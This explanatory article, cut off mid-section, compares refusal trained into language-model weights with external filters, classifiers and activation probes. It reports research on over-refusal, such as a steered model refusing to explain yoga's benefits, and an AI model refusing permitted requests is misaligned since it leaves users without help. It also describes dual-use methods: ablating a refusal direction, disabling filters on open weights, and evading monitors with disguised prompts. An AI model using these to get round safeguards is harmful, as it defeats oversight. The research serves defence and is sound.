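# Building refusal into a language model's weights, compared with adding filters around it

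## What refusal is and where it can be placed

Refusal means declining a request. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece is likely to come next. Developers train the chat versions to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, and most companies also run separate programs, called filters, that check what users send and what the model writes. Users can see the same refusal message with either method, but the difference matters when one part fails or when someone copies the model and runs it without the filters.

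### One request and the places where it can stop

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for malware that steals personal data. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the request first reaches a prompt filter, a second model that classifies text as acceptable or unacceptable. If the filter blocks the request, the main model never receives it. Otherwise, the main model may itself decline, typically with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." If the main model writes the malware, a response filter checks the text before the user sees it.

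Real systems have more safeguards than this. One example is GPT-5.6, a family of three models from July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trained the models to decline such requests, and it tests that training with the surrounding safeguards switched off. In two of the three models, small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) monitor the model's internal numbers as it writes. When those numbers resemble the ones that precede a harmful answer, the system pauses the output, and a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A fast topic classifier also scans every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It passes what it flags to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and can block it. Users who repeatedly seek harmful answers may lose their accounts.

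Native refusal comes from the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, and needs no outside component when the model runs. Secondary refusal comes from something added to the model, such as a filter, a monitor or a safety prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text). For the malware request, the trained apology is native and every other stop is secondary. Even the classifiers that read the model's internal numbers are secondary, because they are separate programs and the model would keep writing without them.

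A model's own refusals and a guardrail's blocks are easy to confuse from the outside. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a simple way to tell them apart in tests. A guardrail that blocks a request replaces the model's answer with a fixed sentence, so testers can count those sentences exactly and credit the other refusals to the model. The guardrail's share of all refusals was 0%, 41–45% or 99%, depending on what the guardrail was given to read, though the 99% came from a setting that no deployed guardrail meets. An ordinary results table would have described all three settings identically. In another comparison, two defended systems looked about equally safe, with 100 and 91 refusals per 100 harmful prompts, but the guardrail had produced 99 of the refusals in one system and none in the other. A defended system's overall refusal rate therefore doesn't show how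 often the model itself refuses unless someone has counted the guardrail's refusals separately.

### Why the line is disputed

Part of the dispute is over words. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules among AI agents, classes input and output classifiers as "intrinsic", along with safety training, because it treats both as shaping what the model is disposed to do. It reserves "external" for limits on what an agent is able to do, regardless of its dispositions. This scheme suits agents, where the alternative to a better-behaved model is often to remove a tool, but it is less useful for judging whether refusal survives when the filter is removed.

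Some refusals are partly native and partly secondary. In September 2026 OpenAI described how it had trained GPT-6 Astra so that the model's refusal boundary can become more conservative for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The stricter behaviour is in the weights, but the flag comes from outside the model.

In a common form of ordinary safety training, human evaluators rate a model's outputs, and the model is then trained on the ratings. This changes the weights, so the resulting refusals are native. But the model may keep the ability to write the harmful answer and only learn to decline. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes this training as adding internal states that lead to refusal, while leaving the states that lead to a harmful answer reachable for anyone who can bypass the refusal states.

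*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) supports that picture. It describes refusal as largely created by the training that follows a model's first, general training. In OLMo-3, an open model, suppressing the internal signal for refusal took the refusal rate from 0.25 to zero, while comprehension stayed intact and scores on moral judgement hardly differed (0.73 and 0.75). This evidence concerns the model's understanding, not how well it writes harmful answers.

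In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce harmful answers. They write that safety training "builds and calibrates a refusal gate without modifying the underlying capabilities." But they also found that after such training, the weights on which harmful answers depend were easier to separate from the weights behind other abilities. These findings can both be true if training leaves the ability intact and only rearranges the weights it depends on. In that case, "native" is a fair label for ordinary trained refusal, but the model may still be able to produce the harmful answer.

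### Three aims inside the model

Developers who change the model itself can try to strengthen its decision to refuse, disrupt the internal processing that leads to a harmful answer, or remove the knowledge that the answer requires.

More or better safety training strengthens a model's decision to refuse. So does steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal numbers while it runs. The added vector is an outside component, so steering gives native refusal only after someone stores the change in the weights. The gains from training can be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the earlier family. A stronger decision to refuse gives no protection in the remaining 8.5% of cases, where Astra did not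 refuse.

Disrupting the internal process that produces harmful answers leaves the model unable to write a usable one even when it fails to refuse. Zou and colleagues argue that the internal states behind a harmful answer do not depend on which attack elicited it, so a defender does not have to foresee every attack. Representation rerouting trains the model to turn those states away from their original direction, while pruning zeroes the weights that harmful answers depend on. The model can retain its knowledge after either operation. For example, the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks.

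To keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, developers either filter it out of the training data or train a finished model to forget it, which researchers call unlearning. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering as promising, though it may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Training datasets are so large that it is hard to confirm all the harmful material is gone. Unlearning looks weaker, since modest further training can reverse it.

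Some researchers doubt that removing hazardous knowledge is the right goal. The same knowledge helps answer harmless questions in biology or medicine, so removing it can make those answers worse too. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead trains a model both to refuse a hazardous question and to predict its hazardous answer. This achieved the best balance of safety and usefulness among the refusal and unlearning methods in the paper's comparison. If that result holds more widely, models that keep hazardous knowledge refuse more selectively than models that lack it.

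The aims lead to different results if the malware request is not refused. A model with only a stronger decision to refuse writes the malware. A model with a broken route should fail while writing it, and Orgad and colleagues did often get incoherent text from pruned models that could no longer refuse. A model without the knowledge should produce fluent code that does not work as malware.

### Weights, activations and directions

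All of these methods work by changing numbers, and a model has two kinds. The weights, also called parameters, stay fixed once training ends, and even a fairly small chat model has billions of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, so they differ from one text to the next. Anthropic's article *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes activations as ordinarily "used, then discarded," and discusses safeguards that read them before they are discarded.

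The computation runs as follows. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, a vector. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

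vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

The MLP's input is the vector with attention's output already added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer passes information to later layers by adding to the residual stream, a researcher can add a vector to it too, and the later layers will process that vector along with everything else.

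A vector of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of numbers per token, but the geometry works the same way. A direction is a vector in that space along which a concept or behaviour varies. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, and they have studied directions for concepts such as truth, humour and sentiment. A direction is called a refusal direction if strengthening it makes a model more likely to refuse.

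The standard way to look for one is difference-in-means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the few token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For each layer and position they averaged the harmful activations (call the average μ) and the harmless ones (ν) and subtracted:

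r = μ − ν

That gave one candidate vector per layer and position. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on another set of prompts while changing other behaviour least.

Averaging cancels out what is peculiar to a single prompt but keeps every average difference between the two sets, including subject matter and tone as well as refusal. The subtraction alone therefore cannot show that r is related to refusal. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing what the model does.

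As a small example, with three numbers in place of thousands, if the harmful average is (4, 1, 0) and the harmless average is (1, 1, 4), subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 0, −4). This vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0, −0.8).

Now a new prompt produces the activation (2, 5, 1). Its component along the direction, or projection, comes from multiplying matching numbers and adding them up:

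0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4

On the same scale, harmful prompts average 2.4 and harmless prompts average −2.6, so this prompt is near the middle, slightly towards the harmful side.

Adding 3 units of the direction gives (2, 5, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (3.8, 5, −1.4). The component is now 3.4, which is above the average for harmful prompts. If the direction governs refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse, whatever the prompt is about. Arditi and colleagues added the whole difference vector, which would be 5 units here. One of their models then refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

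Removing the component means subtracting 0.4 units along the direction: (2, 5, 1) − 0.4 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (1.76, 5, 1.32). This sets the component to zero for every prompt, so the later layers can no longer use this direction to tell prompts apart. It does not make the activation look like a harmless one, whose component would be near −2.6. In the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, removing the component eliminated most refusals of harmful requests.

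The 5 in the middle stays the same throughout because the direction has a zero in that position. Much of the appeal of working with directions is that, in principle, you can change one behaviour without affecting the others. But real directions have few zeros, and a refusal direction may well overlap with something that another task needs.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain a harmful answer that succeed. It depends on which requests the testers chose, which attacks they used, how many tries they allowed and who judged the answers. For example, an attack that works 7% of the time works about 52% of the time if the attacker gets ten independent tries, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons compare unlike quantities for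 reasons of this kind. A precise definition of success can also be a bad one. They point out that nobody should care about the results of a test that counts every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful.

A low attack success rate also doesn't imply a high refusal rate. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to decide whether the answer was harmful. Garbled text is neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker, so a model that responds to harmful requests with garbled text can have a low attack success rate while rarely refusing.

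Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. A standard example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is the question "How to kill a python process", which sounds violent but is about stopping a computer program. Refusal can also be partial. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, criticises training that sorts every request into "comply" or "refuse", and proposes that models give the permissible part of an answer when a question has both legitimate and harmful uses. Testers decide whether such a partial answer counts as over-refusal.

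Attack success rate and over-refusal rate mean little separately, because a model can bring the first to zero by refusing everything and the second to zero by refusing nothing. Less extreme cases are common. For example, *OPIUM* (2026) tests plain refusal steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Attack success fell from 32.50% to 14.06%, but the rate of full answers to harmless requests that sound alarming also fell, from 56.29% to 38.36%.

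*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models, whose over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and found practically no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). Testers therefore need to measure both rates. This finding does not contradict the steering result. Pushing one model harder towards refusal can make it refuse more harmless requests, while models that differ in their training can differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

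OpenAI's biology tests show how a single measure can mislead. On the most severe prompts, GPT-5.4 avoided unsafe answers 96.1% of the time, the best result of the models listed, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.4 also refused about 30% of the harmless biology prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%, so most users would choose GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an outside evaluation, found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. This 66% and OpenAI's 94.3% do not measure the same thing, because the prompts differ and OpenAI counts any answer that is not unsafe as a success, whether or not it is a refusal. SecureBio adds that the best models on its test refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts through model-level and system-level safeguards together, so those scores mix native and secondary refusal.

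Some researchers now treat a gain in refusing harmful prompts as usable only if over-refusal stays within a set limit. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which changes selected weights to make refusal more selective, sets that limit at 10%.

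## Filters and monitors added around a model

Companies add a second layer of refusal to a model in four main ways: safety prompts, classifiers that read the request, classifiers that read the answer as the model writes it, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations.

### Safety prompts

An operator can place a safety prompt before the user's text, for example telling the model to help with cooking and decline questions about weapons. The model processes the prompt and the user's text together as ordinary tokens, so the prompt works only as well as the model follows instructions. If it works, the user receives a refusal in the model's own words. Zhang and colleagues counted a guardrail's fixed sentences, a method that would attribute such a refusal to the model rather than the prompt. To measure how many refusals the prompt causes, a tester has to run the same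 requests with and without it.

An operator can add or rewrite a safety prompt in minutes. But the same weights process both the operator's instructions and the user's text, so an attack that overcomes the model's trained refusal may well overcome the prompt too. A separate classifier can block a request even if the main model would have answered it.

### Classifiers for the request and the answer

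Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes a pair that blocks the chatbot Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are language models that the company fine-tuned (trained further) for this one task.

The input classifier receives the user's whole prompt inside a template that explains the task, and classifies it by predicting the next token. It runs before the main model writes anything, so when it blocks a prompt, the user gets a refusal and no part of an answer. Because it has no information about how the model would reply, Anthropic also trained it to block prompts that try to set up a code, so that the answer can't be understood without the question.

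The output classifier receives the answer without the question. Chat users expect text to appear as the model writes it, so the classifier has to run before the answer is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The user keeps whatever text had already appeared.

To train it, Anthropic used answers with known labels (y = 1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and penalised a wrong estimate at every token, not only the last:

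loss = sum over tokens t of error(y, pₜ) + λ × (error in ordinary next-token prediction)

The constant λ sets how much the second term counts. At the start of training, pₜ is the estimate at token t alone. Over the first three-quarters of training, it gradually becomes the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, where a single high estimate ends the answer.

A classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. In one test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so one attack at first looked like a complete success.

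### How written rules become training data

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in plain English, which sorts content into permitted and forbidden categories. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Anthropic turned the list into training data as follows:

1. A "helpful-only" model, one trained to assist without any safety training, wrote requests covering every category. It then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any accidental refusals.
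2. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new ones, including long prompts and attacks spread over several turns.
4. Anthropic added a large pool of harmless text from outside contractors. It did not use customers' conversations for this.
5. After training, the company searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. On real multi-turn chats, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate.

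Sharma and colleagues call the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal. Without them, a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could easily flag all chemistry. The list also makes the system quick to update, because the company can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new training data.

### What the 2025 tests measured

Two different sets of classifiers produced the paper's best-known results. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending more than 3,000 hours by the company's estimate. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. But these prototype classifiers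 refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so the company could not have used them in a commercial product.

A later, usable version had smaller classifiers and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with automated attacks, whose success rate fell from 86% to under 5%, but human attackers did not try to break it. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the broader constitution, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

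Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers on a sample of the human attackers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The attackers had aimed these prompts at the whole system, including the classifiers, so the sample doesn't obviously favour the classifiers. They had also reworded many questions to look innocent, which probably explains why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers.

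### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed a weakness in the design, in which a classifier saw only one side of the conversation. Attackers could disguise a request or an answer so that it looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that these disguises also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one form of disguise and 32.3% under another. They thought this wide spread suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

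To fix this, they replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches of tokens alongside the prompt. It was harder to bypass but used 50% more computation.

To reduce compute, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a model roughly three times its size, which made the decision. Because a flag from the smaller classifier only triggered this second check, Anthropic could set the classifier to flag generously and accept many false positives. It still accounted for about 77% of the system's compute because it had to process all the traffic.

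The final version replaced it with a linear probe. This does the same arithmetic as the projection in the previous section: it multiplies the activations h by a learned direction w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike steering, a probe does not change the activations. It takes little extra computation because the main model has already computed h. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

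Training the probe posed a problem because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, and the probe would flag harmless text. Anthropic instead gave each token's error more weight the higher the probe had scored that token, so a low score on a harmless opening added almost nothing to the total error. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not stop an answer.

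In use, the probe scores every token as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

For example, if positive scores mean "harmful" and the cut-off is zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to give 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, so the answer continues. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, whereas two external classifiers had more mistakes in common.

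Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. A "serious break" here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computation (oldest system = 100) | Serious breaks found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
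| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly saves a lot of computation, but its improvement in refusals depends on which earlier system it is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. However, the oldest system in their table refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the new one.

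The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. A single break in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the oldest system's 0.019. The target questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours, but experts working outside the reward programme found some for the version with two external classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

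### Why small false-alarm rates matter

Rates like 0.05% look negligible, but harmful requests are rarer still. Take a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The filter wrongly blocks

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

harmless requests. If it also catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones, it blocks about 1,095 in total, and fewer than 9% of those are harmful. Better detection hardly changes this, since catching all 100 would raise the share only to about 9%. Halving the false-alarm rate raises it to 16%.

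Anthropic's two stages reduced the number of refusals. Its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 requests in a million, to a second classifier, and the system refused only about 500 of them. If the probe had blocked all 55,000 itself, the product would have been unusable.

False alarms are a bigger problem in long sessions, where a single one can interrupt hours of work. At a rate of 0.1% per exchange, a session of 50 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. False alarms also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions, and Anthropic's later probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The average rate across all traffic can therefore be very low even if chemists see enough false alarms to find the product irritating.

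Companies do loosen filters to reduce false alarms. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology, which has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

### Probes at Google and Reflection AI

Google also uses probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The probes tested in the paper read only the user's input, so they can flag a request before the answer begins but cannot detect problems that arise in the answer itself.

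When Google chose the thresholds, it counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting reflects the base-rate problem, in which attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks. Google gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless questions about security, because it was willing to block some of those.

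The main technical difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful sentence inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code barely changes the average. That probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Google's preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, and it missed 3%. The same design missed 42% of prompts that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary text classifier on those rewritten prompts, missed 21%, at more than 10,000 times the cost.

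Google therefore also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave fewer errors overall than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Reflection AI, a developer of language models, has extended this method. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that monitors the activations of the company's Beam model, which has roughly 500 billion. The probe keeps a running memory across tokens, so its score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. Reflection AI also labelled the probe's training data passage by passage. When the model properly refuses a harmful request, the request is labelled harmful and the reply harmless, so the score can fall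 again once the model declines.

Reflection AI set the probe's alarm threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Kimi K3 flagged almost none of those sessions, although it judged each one as a whole. Language models also did better than the probe on isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed, so the probe's advantage is in long sessions where a model uses tools.

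The company then replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. With flagged attacks counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe still missed at least one successful attack on 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probe would work against an attacker who can adjust to it.

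Even a probe this small slows the service somewhat. When it shared the main model's processors, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but this took five processors instead of four, so output per processor fell by about 20%.

The way an operator connects a probe affects what the user notices. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes open-source software for running probes, distinguishes two arrangements. An inline probe is part of the path that generates text, and can end a request before the next token appears. A probe can also run alongside that path, which adds no delay, but part of a harmful answer may then reach the user before anyone reacts. The operator must also decide whether, if an inline probe takes too long, the system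 lets the text through, which favours the user's convenience, or stops it, which favours safety. A system can also respond to a flag by switching on steering for that one prompt instead of stopping the request.

### How far laboratories rely on filters

Companies now rely heavily on filters to justify releasing their strongest models. Kramár and colleagues explain that current methods of training a model to reject harmful requests aren't robust enough on their own. Filters suit companies that run their models on their own computers, because anyone with access to the model itself can trivially disable the filters, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

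A filter helped Anthropic bring Fable 5 back to the market in July 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn the model after the US government imposed export controls following the discovery of a jailbreak. The filter, a new classifier, blocks the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic also trains its models to refuse, but it evidently does not consider that training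 sufficient for a general release.

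## The refusal mechanism that safety training creates

Companies rely on filters partly because trained refusal is fragile. Studies of model internals help explain this fragility by showing that, in the chat models studied, refusal depends on a small part of the computation. A developer who wants to strengthen trained refusal needs to know what that part does, because some components that look like the refusal mechanism control something else.

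### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues used difference-in-means to look for refusal directions in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' developers had used two kinds of safety training, so the result doesn't depend on a single training method.

The researchers added each model's refusal direction to the residual stream at a single layer while the model processed 100 harmless instructions. The unaltered models answered nearly all of these instructions, but they began refusing them when the direction was added. This test produced the yoga refusal mentioned earlier. Without the direction, most refusals of harmful requests disappear, so refusal also depends on it.

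This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal. But Arditi and colleagues kept only the best candidate for each model, so the result doesn't show much about how many other directions would also work. They describe the paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find such directions. They also acknowledge that the direction might represent something like harm or danger, which then causes refusal.

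### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Six concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two covered requests that a language model can't fulfil, such as those that treat it as a person with a body. Another two covered questions too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and the last covered harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The researchers tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

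To compare directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always score close to 0, so most of these directions are clearly related. Some of this similarity may be an artefact, since ten of the eleven calculations subtracted the same average for harmless requests. The safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

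Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction. They built a test of 200 prompts on which the unaltered model refused 50 of the 100 requests it should have refused and 50 of the 100 harmless ones. In Gemma, steering along any of the eleven directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for requests it should have refused and at least 93% for harmless ones. Accuracy stayed at about 50% because over-refusals rose about as much as proper refusals.

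These figures alone would be weak evidence, because the directions can't differ much in their effects when a model refuses nearly everything. But weaker steering produced the same trade-off, though the directions for incomplete or impossible requests took effect more gradually. The one clear exception was in Qwen-7B, where the direction for incomplete requests did almost nothing, leaving the two rates at 50% and 47%.

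The directions differed more in how the model refused. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, the model emphasized in its refusals that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

To find out why such different directions have the same main effect, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were active in only one or a few. Steering with ten refusal features again increased both refusal and over-refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect. The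 eleven directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of features that share a core, so adding any of them strengthens it.

Trying to make a model stricter about one subject by steering along a direction for that subject will therefore probably make it stricter about everything, in a tone that suits the subject. The core doesn't account for every refusal, though. Without the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

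### Recognising harm and refusing

The other open question was what the refusal direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at the last token of the user's request and again after the marker tokens that chat software inserts between the request and the answer.

A model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused, can show whether its activations track harm or refusal. Requests that it handles correctly can't, because the harmful ones are also the refused ones. At the end of the request, the activations for these mistakes grouped by harm, so those for a harmful request that the model answered still resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model refused, and the activations for the same request resembled those for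 harmless requests that the model answered.

Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own interpretation. The later activations may also represent harm, and the model may answer some harmful requests because it misclassifies them as harmless. The activations would then group in the same way.

They answered it by steering a model along each direction and asking it whether a harmless request could cause harm. The question followed the request, and the model was supposed to reply "Certainly" or "No". Refusals alone would not tell the two directions apart, because steering along either one can make a model refuse a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so a model can refuse a request and still report that the request is harmless.

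Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do. This fits with the results of Joad and colleagues. Their safety directions were fairly similar, and the widest differences they found involved refusals unrelated to harm.

Later work supports the separation in some models and weakens the case for it in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of the model's judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B, it appeared to reverse 23%, but the effect disappeared in a stricter test against a random direction of the same strength. Across the four models compared, refusal depended specifically on harm in two and on moral content more broadly in a third. The result for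 the fourth was unclear.

*HARC* (2026) found that the angle between the two directions changes from layer to layer, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers. A developer who measures them at only one layer could easily conclude that they are the same, or that they are unrelated.

If models register harm even when they fail to refuse, a monitor could use that signal. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the model's activations at the end of the user's text. On harmful requests that used persuasive arguments, it was 75% accurate with one Qwen model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that reads text, was 17.8% accurate. Like other probes, Latent Guard provides secondary refusal. Its signal may be less dependable than these figures suggest. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*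 (2026) cites a finding that effective jailbreaks also weaken the harm signal.

### Fifty neurons that mostly choose the wording

Directions describe what is in the residual stream, but a developer who wants to edit weights also needs to know which components put it there. Many of these components are neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP. For each token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

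Liu, Li and Wu (2026) studied the 350,208 neurons of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in *Perturbation Probing*. To measure refusal, they took the average score a model gives to first words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtracted the average for first words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". The sign of this gap correctly predicted whether a model would refuse on 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families.

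They then gave each neuron an importance score:

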